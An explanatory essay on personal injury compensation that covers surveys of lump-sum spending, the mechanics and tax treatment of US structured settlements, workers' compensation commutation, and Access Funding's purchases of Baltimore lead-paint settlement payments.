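The Law Commission's *Personal injury compensation* (1994) is the largest of the surveys that followed people with serious injuries. Hazel Genn of University College London carried it out in England and Wales, and the Law Reform Commission quotes its results. People with larger awards had kept a larger share of the money. Of those who received less than £20,000, 24% still had about half or more, compared with 53% of those who received £50,000 to £99,999. Among those who received £100,000 or more, only one in ten had spent everything, and 84% had taken advice about investing, compared with 26% in the bottom group.

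These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that 90% is gone in five years, at least for large awards. However, among people in the top group who had settled more than four years earlier, 45% had spent over half of their award. Some had probably bought a suitable house or were repaying what their families had spent before the settlement, but others may have been on course to run out of money.

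Many recipients were short of money without being reckless. The Independent reported in 1994 that most recipients in the survey, including most of those with £100,000 or more, had drawn on savings and cut their everyday spending. According to Babener, the Law Commission also interviewed nine people with structured settlements, and they too were often dismayed when they later discovered how much their injuries cost. Nine people is a small sample, but their experience suggests that some awards were too small, whether paid as a lump sum or periodically.

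Australian researchers looked more closely at why people got into trouble. The 1983 survey in New South Wales counted recipients as vulnerable if they were on means-tested benefits or had a weekly income below $150, but these criteria did not show whether they had wasted their money. In 1984, the state's law reform commission published 86 detailed case studies of traffic accident victims. More than half of the lump sums that were at least five years old had proved inadequate. The researchers blamed awards that had been too low, failed businesses and mismanagement, but they found only seven people who had mismanaged their money. Two of them had brain damage from their accidents that could explain the mismanagement.

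Ten of the 86 had arranged their investments so that they could claim social security. This is relevant to the argument about taxpayers because these recipients cost the public money by planning carefully.

A newer American survey, conducted in 2025, comes from MetLife, which sells annuities. *Most Personal Injury Structured Settlement Annuity Recipients Report That Receiving Annuity Payments* reports that 45% of lump-sum recipients used money from their settlements to pay down debt in the first year and 41% spent some on medical or long-term care. Some also bought a vehicle (39%) or took vacations (18%). According to *MetLife's 2025 Personal Injury Settlement Study*, a summary by the trade association NSSTA, the survey covered 503 people who had received at least $25,000, and the average award was $324,148.

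The association reports that 49% of lump-sum recipients regretted a spending decision from the first year. MetLife's own announcement applies "almost half" only to the smaller group of recipients who had made a significant purchase. The association also reports that 51% of people who took cash had cut back on discretionary spending because they were afraid of running out. That suggests worry more than extravagance, but the worry is still a drawback of a lump sum, since somebody with a guaranteed income for life could spend each check with less fear.

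None of these surveys can show whether periodic payments would have left the same people better off. Recipients and their lawyers usually chose the form of payment, so the groups differed from the start. In the 1959 Michigan interviews, for example, 36% of the lump-sum recipients had been off work for more than six months, compared with 15% of the 144 workers who received weekly payments. The lump-sum recipients were probably more badly hurt, so they might have struggled under either arrangement.

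### Telling waste from a paid-off mortgage

Whether someone has spent a lump sum too quickly depends on how long it was supposed to last. The recipient from earlier needs $50,000 a year for 30 years and can earn 3% after inflation, so the award is about $980,000. After five years, about $871,000, or 89%, should be left. If the loss lasted only ten years, the award would be about $427,000, and about $229,000, or 54%, should be left after five years. Having spent 45% of the award by then would be about right for the ten-year loss but far too much for the 30-year loss.

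Hardly any of the surveys compared how long an award lasted with how long it was meant to last. A consultant to the trade association told Babener that this gap was one reason the industry had never been able to prove its case. An award meant to last six years might be gone in four, and one meant to last fifty might be gone in five. It is unclear whether both should count as dissipation.

What recipients bought matters as much as how fast they spent the money. Plant, the law professor who repeated the 90% claim, also wrote that about 40% of the lump-sum recipients in Michigan had failed to conserve their money to replace lost wages. But that figure included workers who had paid off a mortgage, repaid other debts, started a business or bought stocks. The Michigan researchers asked what people spent money on but did not report how much went on each item, so a worker who spent $20 on a kitchen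 chair would look the same as one who spent $2,000 on furniture.

Repaying debt is often the best use of a lump sum. Paying off a $10,000 loan at 12% saves $1,200 a year in interest, while the same $10,000 in a safe investment at 3% earns $300. Buying a house is harder to judge. It ends rent payments for life and may be the only way to get a bathroom that fits a wheelchair, but the money spent on it is no longer available to pay a nurse. The Edinburgh researchers found that recipients had usually saved whatever they had not spent on property, which is sensible if enough remained for care.

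Investing a lump sum is not always prudent either. The 1947 railroad survey found that recipients invested more than half of the money they had used, but the researchers worried that few of the investments were large enough to replace a lost wage. A business can also fail even if its owner works hard, as some businesses in New South Wales did.

Spending on something unrelated to the injury may also help the recipient. Babener quotes Ellen Pryor, a law professor, on a mother who spends part of her settlement on schooling and therapy for her child. This leaves the mother less tired and worried, and she may recover faster. A court that let her spend the money only on medical bills would have prevented this.

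Some officials thought that lump sums could help people return to work. Pennsylvania's labor department said in *The Department of Labor and Industry*, an account of its own activities, that they often had "a direct bearing" on a disabled worker's rehabilitation. A later study followed 2,138 Michigan workers who were injured in 2004 and took lump sums. WCRI's *Return to Work After a Lump-Sum Settlement* explains that the money might let people stop working, or the end of the claim might encourage them to start again. Safety+Health's *Lump-sum payments do not hurt return to work* reports that 25% had a job when they were paid and 32% had one a year later, although employment fell among older workers. The study had no similar group on weekly payments, so the rise could simply reflect healing. About two-thirds were still out of work a year later, so for most of the workers the lump sum had to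 replace their wages.

### Lottery winners and soldiers

It is hard to compare injured people who take lump sums with those who do not, because the injury itself changes their finances. Studying lottery winners avoids this problem, since the size of a prize depends mostly on luck.

*The Ticket to Easy Street* (Hankins, Hoekstra and Skiba, 2011) compared Florida lottery winners who received $50,000 to $150,000 with people who won much less, and found that a large prize postponed bankruptcy but did not prevent it. Vanderbilt University's *Lotteries from big bucks to bankruptcy* (2009) reports that the bigger winners were less likely to go bankrupt immediately than people who won under $10,000, but 50% more likely to go bankrupt three to five years later.

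The 2008 draft of *The Ticket to Easy Street* matched 34,987 winners of one Florida lottery game with bankruptcy records, using names and counties. After adjusting for changes in the game and the economy, it found that large and small winners had gone bankrupt at similar rates before they won, which supports treating the size of the prize as luck. The typical large prize was $65,000, enough to cover the unsecured debt of about $52,000 that people who went bankrupt in the year before winning had owed.

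This is better evidence than the surveys of injured people that a windfall may not fix someone's finances. Only 1,934 of the 34,987 winners, or about 5.5%, filed for bankruptcy within five years, so it does not show that most winners lose everything. It also compares large lump sums with small ones, not with periodic payments. Receiving $500 a month might have kept more people out of bankruptcy, or they might have borrowed against it.

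Injured people also differ from lottery winners in ways that should make them more careful. Babener points out that lottery winnings are a windfall, while an injury award replaces wages and pays for care. Experiments suggest that people spend unexpected money more readily than money they were counting on. Lottery winners also all chose to buy tickets, so they may have been less careful with money to begin with.

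Choices about military severance show how strongly people prefer money now. In the early 1990s, the shrinking US armed forces offered over 65,000 departing members a choice between an annuity and a lump sum. Pleeter and Warner (2001), in *The Personal Discount Rate*, calculated that the lump sum was the better deal only for someone who discounted the future at more than 17% a year. At that rate, $1,000 due in ten years is worth about $208 today. Most took the lump sum anyway, which saved taxpayers $1.7 billion.

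That is a very expensive preference, but it may not be a fixed trait of soldiers. IDA, a defense research institute, describes a later choice in which service members could take $30,000 in their fifteenth year in exchange for a smaller pension. Their decisions implied an average discount rate of only 5.7%, at which the same $1,000 is worth about $574. The later group could plan ahead and stay in their jobs, while many in the first group had to start a new life. A newly injured person with rent due is probably more like the first group. Both studies show which payment people chose, but not what they did with the money. Taking a lump sum to pay off a debt at 20% interest might be a good decision.

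### Who should decide

The money belongs to the recipients, even if some of them waste it. Nobody told Pfeifer, the injured barge worker, how to spend his wages before he slipped on the ice, so it is not obvious why a court should control how he spends the damages that replace them. The law also generally lets people spend an inheritance or the proceeds of a house sale badly.

A pension can support someone for life and still treat them as incapable of managing their own affairs. Adam Scales, a law professor whom Babener quotes, objects that the structured settlement industry portrays claimants as people who lack self-control and will probably end up on welfare, which many Americans hold in contempt. Holdren makes a related criticism of the early reformers. In LAWCHA's summary, they cared more about distributing money than about recognizing injured workers as fellow human beings with dignity.

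In Genn's interviews for the Law Commission, cited in the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers' *Working Party on Structured Settlements*, people who preferred a lump sum gave reasons that included personal control, the chance to invest and an end to the claim. Few British claimants took periodic payments while these were voluntary. In 2001–2002, fewer than 10% of National Health Service claims above £100,000 involved a structured settlement (Lewis 2010, *The indexation of periodical payments of damages in tort*). But the low uptake may partly reflect lawyers' habits, and the health service also had to agree to any structured settlement.

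One reply to the autonomy objection is that wasting a lump sum affects other people. The Illinois judges noted that the public had already paid for Johnson's compensation through the price of the company's goods, and would pay again if she needed charity. In 1999, a congressional tax committee made a similar point about Medicaid, the public health insurance program for poor Americans. Someone who spends the money meant for future care can fall back on Medicaid, so taxpayers have some reason to encourage regular payments. This argument is strongest for the part of an award that covers care, and much weaker for compensation for pain, which the state would not otherwise have paid.

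Another reply is that people may want protection from their own impatience. A recipient who plans to make the money last thirty years may still find it hard to refuse a brother who needs a loan. Choosing an annuity at the start is one way to stick to the plan, and a state can offer that choice without requiring it.

Autonomy also matters less when somebody else controls the money. A child cannot manage an award, and a person with a severe brain injury may not be able to either. Lewis cites a 2000 headline in *The Times* about a father who had used half his son's £400,000 payout. Monthly payments would have limited how much the father could take at once.

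Some of the reasons for periodic payments apply even to careful recipients, who may live longer than expected and run out of money. Manitoba's law reform commission took roughly this view in 1987. It accepted that some people squander their awards, but did not think preventing this was enough to justify periodic payments without their other advantages.

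## How a structured settlement works

An injured person who wants a steady income could take a lump sum and buy an annuity with it. In a structured settlement, the defendant funds the annuity without first paying the recipient, and a company uninvolved in the injury takes over the duty to pay. The recipient may get the same monthly check either way, but the tax is different, and the defendant is free of the debt from the start.

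### From the defendant's money to the recipient's check

Take the recipient who needs $50,000 a year for 30 years, and suppose again that safe investments earn 3% after inflation. Polsky and Hellwig (2010), in *Taxing Structured Settlements*, describe the usual transaction, which in this case would go as follows:

1. The recipient gives up the claim, and the defendant or its liability insurer promises thirty yearly payments of $50,000.
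2. The defendant or liability insurer pays about $980,000, the present value of those payments, to an assignment company.
3. The assignment company takes over the duty to make the payments, and the recipient agrees to look only to this company for the money.
4. The assignment company uses the $980,000 to buy an annuity from a life insurer, which is nearly always its own affiliate.
5. The life insurer sends each payment directly to the recipient.

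The tax code's name for this transfer of the duty to pay is a qualified assignment, provided it meets certain conditions.

Most settlements also include an upfront cash payment. According to Plant's *Periodic Payment of Damages for Personal Injury* (1984), this normally covers past losses and immediate needs, such as a wheelchair van, and often the lawyer's fee. Only compensation for future losses is paid over time. The schedule can also include larger sums on set dates, such as when the recipient's children reach college age.

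The assignment company owns the annuity and has the life insurer send the checks to the recipient, who holds only the assignment company's promise to pay. Under the original tax rules, the recipient had to be a general creditor, with no first claim on any particular asset if the assignment company failed. In 1988 Congress let recipients take a security interest in the annuity, so they could seize it if the assignment company defaulted.

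This right turned out to be worth little, according to *Law Firm Suggests Replacement of Settlement Provision to Improve Tax Fairness* by Higgins (2011), the tax lawyer who drafted the original bill. He points out that assignment companies have almost no other debts and nearly all hold annuities from their own affiliates, so an assignment company would default only if the life insurer did. The recipient would then be seizing an annuity that had already stopped paying.

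The defendant, meanwhile, has paid in full and owes nothing more. Lawyers call this replacement of one debtor by another a novation. A 2024 letter ruling from the IRS, the federal tax agency, quotes an assignment agreement that gives the defendant "a full and complete discharge" from the recipient's claim for periodic payments. The tax regulations, in eCFR's *Economic performance when certain liabilities are assigned or are extinguished*, also treat the defendant as having performed when it pays the assignment company, even though the recipient will wait decades for some of the money. Polsky and Hellwig say assignments are so common because they let defendants and insurers "close their books".

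If the defendant is an AI firm that shuts down after making three of 30 annual payments, the other 27 will still arrive. But the recipient has nobody to ask for more money if the injury turns out to be worse than expected.

If the parties leave out the assignment, the defendant keeps the duty to pay and may buy an annuity for itself to cover the cost. Plant noted that most plans avoid relying on a defendant's unsecured promise because the risk of bankruptcy is too great.

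In 1910, Miles Dawson suggested that an employer going out of business could buy an annuity for its injured workers. In a structured settlement, the defendant buys the annuity at the outset, while it still has money, though this works only if it had enough to begin with.

### Payments for life

The recipient may need the money for more or less than 30 years, so an insurer can instead promise $50,000 a year for as long as the recipient lives. These payments are called life-contingent.

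Suppose the insurer covers many similar people, half of whom will live for 20 years and half for 40. At 3%, the payments cost $744,000 for someone who lives 20 years and $1,156,000 for someone who lives 40. The average is $950,000, so the insurer could charge that much per person, plus its costs and profit, without knowing who would live longer. A recipient who invested alone would need the full $1,156,000 to be sure the money would last 40 years.

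A serious injury can make the annuity cheaper by shortening the person's life expectancy. Plant wrote that life insurers had extensive experience with such people, whom they called "substandard lives". If the insurer expects half of a badly injured group to live for 10 years and half for 30, the average cost falls to about $703,000. Alternatively, $950,000 would buy each of them about $67,500 a year. Someone who lived longer than expected, for 40 years, would receive the larger payments throughout.

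The drawback is that payments stop when the recipient dies, even if that happens after two years and leaves children without support. Many plans therefore guarantee payments for a fixed term and continue them afterward for as long as the recipient lives. A 20-year guarantee would raise the price for the badly injured group from $703,000 to about $862,000, because the insurer would keep paying the families of those who died after ten years. The price for the healthier group would not change, since all of them live at least 20 years. The guarantee would therefore remove about two-thirds of the discount for a shortened life.

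These figures are in today's money, but an annuity usually pays a set number of dollars. The contract could raise the payments by 2% a year, and the price would stay about the same if the insurer earned roughly 5% before inflation. If inflation then ran at 4%, the thirtieth payment would buy only as much as $28,000 buys today. The recipient therefore still bears much of the risk of inflation, although the insurer has taken on the risk that he or she lives a long time.

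### Why the recipient cannot control the annuity

Polsky and Hellwig give tax as the reason the recipient does not simply take the money and buy the annuity, even though the assignment company only adds a step.

Section 104(a)(2) of the Internal Revenue Code (United States Code, *Compensation for injuries or sickness*, 2011) exempts damages for physical injury, except punitive damages, from income tax, "whether as lump sums or as periodic payments". If a recipient invests a lump sum, the investment income is taxable. In a structured settlement, each entire payment counts as damages, so the investment income included in it is also exempt.

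In the $50,000 example, someone who paid $980,000 for the annuity would receive $1.5 million over 30 years. Ignoring inflation, about 35% of each payment, or $17,300, would count as investment income. At a tax rate of 20%, the recipient would owe nearly $3,500 a year. The same payments through a structured settlement would be tax-free.

The defendant, rather than the recipient, may gain the tax benefit of a structured settlement. The Joint Committee on Taxation (1999), whose staff advise Congress, gave the example of a $100,000 annuity that pays $10,000 a year for life. A recipient who bought it with a lump sum might keep $9,500 a year after tax. If the defendant instead spent $95,000 on a structured settlement that paid $9,500 a year tax-free, the recipient would be no worse off and the defendant would save $5,000 at taxpayers' expense.

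Section 130 deals with the assignment company. If the company had to pay income tax on the $980,000, it could not afford the annuity it had promised to buy. The section therefore exempts the money, up to the cost of the annuity. The main conditions, from the United States Code's *Certain personal injury liability assignments* (2011), are:

- the payments must be "fixed and determinable as to amount and time of payment";
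- the recipient must not be able to accelerate, defer, increase or decrease them;
- the assignment company must not owe more than the defendant did;
- the company must fund the payments with an annuity from a licensed insurer or with US government debt, and buy it within 60 days of the assignment, before or after.

To satisfy two older tax doctrines, Higgins included the ban on changing the payments. Under the doctrine of constructive receipt, people owe tax on money as soon as they could take it, even if they choose to wait. Under the economic benefit doctrine, people can owe tax as soon as somebody irrevocably sets money aside for them. Polsky and Hellwig describe an employer that put $10,500 in trust for an employee in 1945, to pay out over the next two years. The Tax Court held that the employee owed tax on all of it for 1945. If recipients could cash in their annuities whenever they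 liked, the IRS could argue that they had already received a lump sum and owed tax on everything it earned afterward.

The requirement for fixed payments came from Treasury officials, who worried that assignment companies would build up untaxed reserves against uncertain future payments. Senator Baucus and others valued periodic payments as protection against squandering, but the detailed rules came mostly from tax lawyers trying to solve tax problems. Those rules stop a recipient from speeding up a payment to fix a roof, for example, but not from selling future payments to a finance company, which is called factoring.

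Payments have also come to count as "fixed" even if their dollar amounts vary. Higgins reports that in 1998 the IRS let up to half of an annuity's benefits follow the stock market. A May 2026 ruling, summarized in Ezel's *Private Letter Ruling 202621001* (2026), accepted yearly payments that rise and fall with a market index but never drop below a guaranteed minimum. In both cases a formula set at the start determines the payments. A payment that grew because the recipient needed more nursing would be much harder to fit within the rule.

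The restriction to physical injuries, which Congress added to section 130 in 1986 and to section 104(a)(2) in 1996, could exclude some harms caused by AI. Under the 1996 amendment, as reproduced by Code Publishing, emotional distress is not a physical injury, but damages that cover medical care for it remain exempt. Someone whose neck was broken by a driverless car would clearly qualify. A patient who lost money after an AI assistant leaked their records probably would not. A child who became depressed after talking to a chatbot, without being physically hurt, might get the exemption only for the cost of treatment.

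### How the business grew

Lawyers first used structured settlements in Canada, for children born with severe defects after their mothers took thalidomide during pregnancy. The practice spread in the United States in the 1970s, as injury awards grew and higher interest rates made future payments cheaper to fund.

At first it was unclear how much of each payment was exempt from tax. In 1977, the IRS ruled that every payment was exempt in a case where the federal government had set up a trust to pay the medical bills of someone injured at a government facility. Two rulings in 1979 extended this to payments from a defendant's insurer. In one of them, the insurer had bought an annuity to cover monthly payments but kept ownership of it, so the injured person could rely only on the insurer's general credit. Polsky and Hellwig find the 1979 rulings hard to reconcile with earlier cases, in which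 a promise from an outside company was usually taxable as soon as someone received it.

Higgins was then working for an assignment company unconnected to any life insurer. His firm repeatedly wrote to assure injured people that their payments would be tax-free, and eventually suggested that its client ask Congress to put the rule into law. A bill reached the House in July 1981. The Treasury questioned whether investment income should be exempt at all. The life insurers' association, which represented 550 companies, asked Congress to withdraw the bill because it seemed to let assignment companies account for reserves in a way that only insurers could. Congress addressed this objection by limiting the exemption to the price of the annuity. The vast majority of assignment companies are now affiliates of life insurers.

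President Reagan signed the bill on January 14, 1983. It is generally known as the Periodic Payment Settlement Act of 1982, although Higgins says it had no official name. Plant cites estimates by the head of a structured settlement firm that the value of periodic payment plans rose from $70 million in 1980 to $250 million in 1981 and $1 billion in 1982. Most of that growth came before the law took effect, so the IRS rulings and high interest rates probably contributed more to it than the law did.

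In 1997 Congress extended qualified assignments to workers' compensation. The House report, which Higgins quotes, explained that state regulators supervised the solvency of insurers but might not do the same for employers that paid claims themselves. H. V. Mercer had worried about the pensions of such self-insured companies in 1910. The 1997 change gave these companies a tax-favored way to transfer those pensions to an insurer.

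Most injured people have still taken lump sums. The Joint Committee on Taxation cited a 1997 survey of 1,763 business liability claims that each paid at least $75,000. Only 12.2% of them used a structured settlement. The survey left out medical malpractice, where many patients need care for life, so it may understate how often the worst injuries lead to periodic payments. To explain the low share, the committee's staff suggested that some people overestimated what they could earn by investing a lump sum. The staff also suspected that defendants were trying to keep the whole tax benefit, which was possible because an injured person has only one defendant to bargain with.

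The business has grown since then. NSSTA's *Reflecting on 2025* reports that structured settlements helped tens of thousands of people that year, and NSSTA's *The State of the Structured Settlement Industry in 2026* describes record sales and new insurers entering the market. Neither article gives a dollar total. The trade association attributes the growth partly to larger settlements and higher interest rates.

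### When a court orders payments over time

A structured settlement requires both sides to agree. American judges have generally refused to impose periodic payments unless a statute allowed them. *Periodic Payment Awards* (Steiner, 1988) traces the first periodic verdict in an American injury case to Oklahoma, where a jury awarded $150 a month for 20 years. The state's supreme court said the verdict should not have taken this form but let it stand because neither side had objected.

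States began to change the rule in 1975, when doctors were going on strike over the cost of malpractice insurance. Legislators hoped that insurers would need less cash on hand if they could pay large judgments over time, and would then charge doctors less. A model law from 1980 let either side ask for periodic payments if the claim for future damages exceeded $100,000. A defendant that asked for them had to show it could provide security.

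Steiner explains that a defendant who buys an annuity to fund court-ordered periodic payments may still owe those payments if the annuity fails. A qualified assignment would end that duty, but the defendant has to arrange one.

Courts also need rules for matters that the parties to a settlement can decide for themselves. New York's Civil Practice Law and Rules (CPLR) has one set for medical malpractice, in article 50-A, and another for other injury claims, in article 50-B. The topics in the New York State Bar Association's *Periodic Payments of Future Damages Awards* include the discount rate, security for the payments, sanctions for missing them, conversion to a lump sum and the recipient's death. New York later amended article 50-A to simplify it and drop periodic payments in some cases.

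In Texas, a defendant in a medical negligence case can ask to pay for future medical care in installments. *Dulling the Pain of Future Damages* (Berlin, 2020) describes the case of Robert Detrick, who won $3 million from a nursing facility, Regent Care, for his future care. Regent asked to pay all of it over time. The trial judge allowed installments for only $256,358, and the Texas Supreme Court upheld the order in 2020. The evidence at trial had put Detrick's life expectancy at six to eight years, but Regent had not shown how much his care would cost in any particular year. A Texas defendant who wants to pay over time therefore has to present evidence to support a payment schedule.

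Detrick died 16 months after the trial court's decision. If the judge had spread the $3 million evenly over seven years and ended the payments at Detrick's death, Regent would have owed about $570,000.

Plant thought it fair to stop paying for medical care and pain once the injured person had died, since the heirs would otherwise receive a windfall. But LSU Law's *Structured Settlements* objects that under most proposals for periodic payments, the defendant pays less if the recipient's needs shrink but does not pay more if the court underestimated them. Under such a rule, Regent would have saved money when Detrick died early but paid nothing extra if he had lived for 20 years. A life-contingent annuity avoids this imbalance because the defendant pays the same price however long the recipient lives.

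## Turning periodic payments back into cash

Someone who receives a monthly check may still need $20,000 next week. In workers' compensation, the traditional solution is commutation, in which the payer replaces the remaining payments with a lump sum. Someone with a structured settlement can sell future payments to a finance company, which is called factoring. Both generally need approval from a judge or a state board. Commutation laws often set the price as well, whereas a factoring company pays whatever the recipient will accept.

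### England's 75% rule

In England, the right to convert weekly payments into a lump sum belonged to the employer. The 1897 compensation act, quoted in a judgment in the case-law database BAILII, let an employer "redeem" the payments after making them for six months. If the two sides could not agree on the amount, an arbitrator set it. For permanently disabled workers, the 1906 act replaced the arbitrator's judgment with a formula. The employer had to pay enough to buy a life annuity worth 75% of the weekly payments.

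Suppose a worker received £1 a week, or £52 a year, and had 30 years to live. At 3% interest, an annuity paying the same amount would cost about £1,019. The employer could end the debt for about £764, the price of an annuity paying £39 a year. The worker lost a quarter of the income, but no longer depended on the employer staying in business or risked a review that might cut the payments.

The employer could also choose whom to buy out. If the annuity's price reflected an average life expectancy, it made sense for the employer to buy out a worker who looked likely to live to 90 and keep paying one who looked likely to die soon.

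The House of Lords set some limits on redeeming weekly payments for a lump sum. In *Clawley v Carlton Main Colliery Co Ltd* (1918), it refused to let an employer redeem a weekly payment that was smaller than the full compensation owed, because the formula applied only to payments that covered the whole liability. In *Russell v Rudd* (1923), it allowed a court registrar to object to a lump sum that the employer and worker had agreed on. But a worker could not insist on a lump sum.

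Ireland's *Workmen's Compensation Act, 1934* still used the 75% formula for permanently disabled workers between 21 and 50.

### New Jersey makes commutation an exception

Under New Jersey's 1911 law, a judge could order commutation if it was "in the interest of justice". The Supreme Court of New Jersey's *New York Shipbuilding Co. v. Buchanan* (1913) shows how much that standard left undecided. Benjamin Buchanan's employer agreed that it owed him $7.91 a week for 400 weeks, a total of $3,164 over nearly eight years. He wanted the money at once, and the trial judge approved.

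Buchanan's lawyer argued that his client's health might improve if he could spend a large sum on it immediately. The lawyer said doctors would testify to this but never called them, and the testimony the judge did hear suggested otherwise. The judge's only stated reason for the lump sum was his opinion that Buchanan should have it. The higher court reversed the order and sent the case back for proper findings of fact, so Buchanan could still have won with better evidence.

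By then the legislature had tightened the rule with a 1913 amendment, which called commutation "a departure from the normal method of payment" and allowed it only in unusual circumstances. The court treated the amendment as a guide to what the 1911 law had meant.

The current version, in the New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Commutation of award* (2023), says that compensation replaces wages and should be paid the same way. It allows commutation when, for example, the recipient is leaving the United States or the employer has sold most of its business, but not to pay a debt, a doctor or a lawyer. The lump sum is the present value of the payments, discounted at 5% simple interest. On those terms, Buchanan's $3,164 would have been worth about $2,680 at the start.

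The ban on cashing in an award to pay debts stops an injured worker from paying off an expensive loan, but it also gives creditors less reason to press the worker to cash in.

Judges elsewhere were just as strict. *The Sangamon County Mining Company vs. Industrial Commission et al* (Thompson, 1925) concerned Nellie Healy, an Illinois widow who received $14 a week. She wanted a lump sum to repair her house, rent it out for about $40 a month, and move a cheaper house onto the lot next door to live in. The Illinois Supreme Court objected that this would use up nearly the whole award and bring in at most $480 a year, when she already said she could not live on the $728 a year she was receiving. The court did not compare the two incomes over her lifetime, even though the weekly payments would eventually end and she could have rented out the house for decades.

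Healy also had a sick daughter, and a doctor had recommended a different climate. The court left her free to ask for a smaller lump sum, but wanted evidence from a doctor and from someone who knew what a new roof cost. Emma Johnson had the same difficulty with her roof nine years later.

The New York Appellate Division (1920), with two judges dissenting, reversed a lump-sum award of $5,258.85 to a widow who planned to buy a farm in Iowa. She earned less than $10 a week washing and scrubbing, which the court took as a sign that she was not making the most of her opportunities.

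In all these cases, the employer's side had challenged the lump sum. When a worker and an insurer both wanted a lump sum, neither had any reason to appeal.

### How lump sums became common anyway

Legislatures had meant commutation to be rare. By 1939, lump sums were nearly as common as periodic awards in some states, according to Hotchner (1939), in *Payment of Attorney's Fees by Lump Sum Award Under Workmen's Compensation Acts*. The figures varied widely:

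| State and period | Share of cases with a lump sum |
|---|---|
| Oregon, 1932 | 50%, down from at least 80% at one time |
| Illinois, 1927–28 | Over a third of eligible cases |
| Wisconsin, 1920–24 | About 20% |

In Illinois, lump sums were paid in over a third of eligible cases but accounted for nearly 60% of the money paid across all eligible cases. The larger awards, which were supposed to last longest, were therefore more likely to be converted to lump sums. Only a few years earlier, the state's supreme court had told Healy that lump sums should be the exception.

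Hotchner blamed commutation mostly on lawyers. A Texas worker named Howell was due $7.20 a week for 401 weeks and had promised his lawyer a third. If the award had been paid weekly, the lawyer would have collected $2.40 a week for nearly eight years, leaving Howell $4.80. The court allowed the whole award to be paid as a lump sum, partly because what remained after the fee was too little to support his family.

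Some of the evidence against lawyers is weaker than it looks. Hotchner quotes average fees of 36% of the award in Wisconsin and 40% in Michigan, but these are fees in negligence suits, from reports published between 1907 and 1911, before either state's compensation system began operating. Workers also had their own reasons to want cash, and a lawyer who would get only 5% of a small award might not take the case.

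Still, limits on lawyers' fees may have helped by giving lawyers less reason to push for a lump sum, though the evidence comes from only three states. Wisconsin capped fees at $100 and Wyoming at $50, and Hotchner saw no sign of abuse in either state. In Texas, where a lawyer could take a third, commutation had become the usual practice.

Missouri had just adopted Hotchner's preferred solution, paying the lawyer at once without commuting the rest of the award. In one case the lawyers received $1,056.60, and the widow kept an income of about $14 a week for 260 weeks. New Jersey could not do this because it banned commuting payments to cover lawyers' fees. Oregon also reversed the trend toward lump sums, which fell markedly after it amended its law in 1933.

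Lump sums have since become the usual way to resolve a serious workers' compensation claim. *(Re)assessing the Grand Bargain* (Spieler 2016) reports that about 75% of American claims involve only medical care, and 61% of the rest involve only temporary benefits for workers who cannot work at all. The remaining claims, roughly 10% of the total, may involve permanent disability, and the "vast majority" of these settle for a lump sum.

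Such a settlement may end a claim that the insurer still disputes, whereas commutation converts an award that the worker already has. When the claim is disputed, the settlement amount also reflects the chance that the worker would lose. As Spieler notes, workers in most states still pay their lawyers out of their benefits, so lawyers still have a reason to prefer a single payment.

### How a finance company prices the payments

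In July 2014, an 18-year-old from Baltimore sold Access Funding, a Maryland finance company, his right to $300 a month for 20 years. The Maryland Attorney General's *AG v Access Funding Complaint*, filed in 2016, calls him S.K. and gives three values for the same $72,000 of payments:

| Valuation | Yearly discount rate | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Present value at the federal rate | 2.4% | $56,344 |
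| Price an investor paid Access Funding | 6.5% | $39,116 |
| Cash for S.K. | 25.5% | $12,116 |

The buyer of a payment stream usually offers an amount of cash, which implies a discount rate. One finds the rate by trying different values in the present value formula until the payments are worth exactly the cash offered. For S.K., that rate was 25.5%. The first 41 checks would repay the buyer's $12,116, and another 199 would follow. At such a high rate, distant payments add almost nothing to the price, and the last $300 added about $2.

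S.K.'s payments came from an affiliate of Berkshire Hathaway, one of the largest insurance groups in the world. Investors usually discounted such payments at 4% to 7%, while 25.5% is a rate a lender might charge someone who could easily default. Access Funding had already found an investor before the sale went through, so it more than tripled its money without waiting for the payments to come due.

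The gap between $56,344 and $12,116 overstates what S.K. lost by choosing this buyer, because no investor would have accepted a return of 2.4%. A fairer measure is the $27,000 difference between what the investor paid and what S.K. received. Access Funding had some costs, such as finding him and going to court, but they would have to be enormous to explain that margin.

Under New Jersey's commutation formula, payments like S.K.'s would have been worth about $49,000. A New Jersey worker who persuades a judge to allow commutation gets a price set by law. The tax rules on structured settlements prevented S.K. from asking the insurer for a similar deal.

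### Court approval and the 40% tax

Finance companies began buying structured settlement payments in the late 1980s, mostly without involving a court. States then started to require a judge's approval, and in 2002 Congress added a federal tax to make that requirement hard to avoid. A company that buys payments without a state court's approval owes 40% of the difference between the total payments and the price. On S.K.'s sale, the tax would have been nearly $24,000, almost all of the margin on the resale.

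The company avoids the tax only if a court finds that the sale is in the recipient's best interest, taking into account the welfare of any dependents. The recipient does not have to be in financial trouble, so a judge might approve a sale to pay for a home or college. This standard gives recipients more freedom than New Jersey's commutation rule.

Maryland had passed its own law in 2000. Under the earlier wording of Maryland Courts and Judicial Proceedings, the judge had to find that the sale was "necessary, reasonable, or appropriate" and unlikely to cause undue hardship. The recipient also had to receive independent professional advice. The Maryland Attorney General explains that the recipient had to hire the adviser, who could not have ties to the buyer or be paid by it.

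### The lead-paint sales in Baltimore

Many of Access Funding's customers had swallowed or breathed in lead from old paint as children, which can cause lasting cognitive damage. They had sued, and their structured settlements were meant to support them as adults. According to the Maryland Attorney General, the company searched court records for people who had just turned 18 or were about to. It put up billboards offering cash for lead-paint settlements, and its salespeople brought food and electronics to customers' homes.

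Between 2013 and 2015, the company asked Maryland courts to approve at least 189 sales, and they approved at least 158, or 84%. The approved sales involved 100 people, some of whom sold more than once. By the state's count, the company paid at most $7.5 million for $32.6 million in future payments, which had a present value of about $24.5 million. At least 70% of the sales involved someone who had sued over lead paint.

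Twin brothers, Tyrell and Tyree D., were each due about $1,900 a month for 40 years, starting around their twenty-first birthday. They sold all the payments in six transactions. These had a present value of about $1.3 million, and the brothers received at most $302,256 between them.

The safeguard of independent advice failed. Access Funding named the same lawyer, Charles Smith, as the adviser in 155 of the 158 approved sales. The Maryland Attorney General alleged that Smith was a lifelong friend of the company's chief operating officer and usually spent less than five minutes on the phone with each customer. One call lasted three minutes at most. When one customer told Smith she wanted to cancel, he told the sales team and suggested they call her.

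The court papers also did not mention that the company lent customers money before the hearing, often calling it a bonus, and had them sign a promise to "cooperate fully" in getting the sale approved. A customer who had signed this might not feel free to tell the judge about any doubts. From June 2013, the company filed all its petitions in Prince George's County, although most of the sellers lived in Baltimore.

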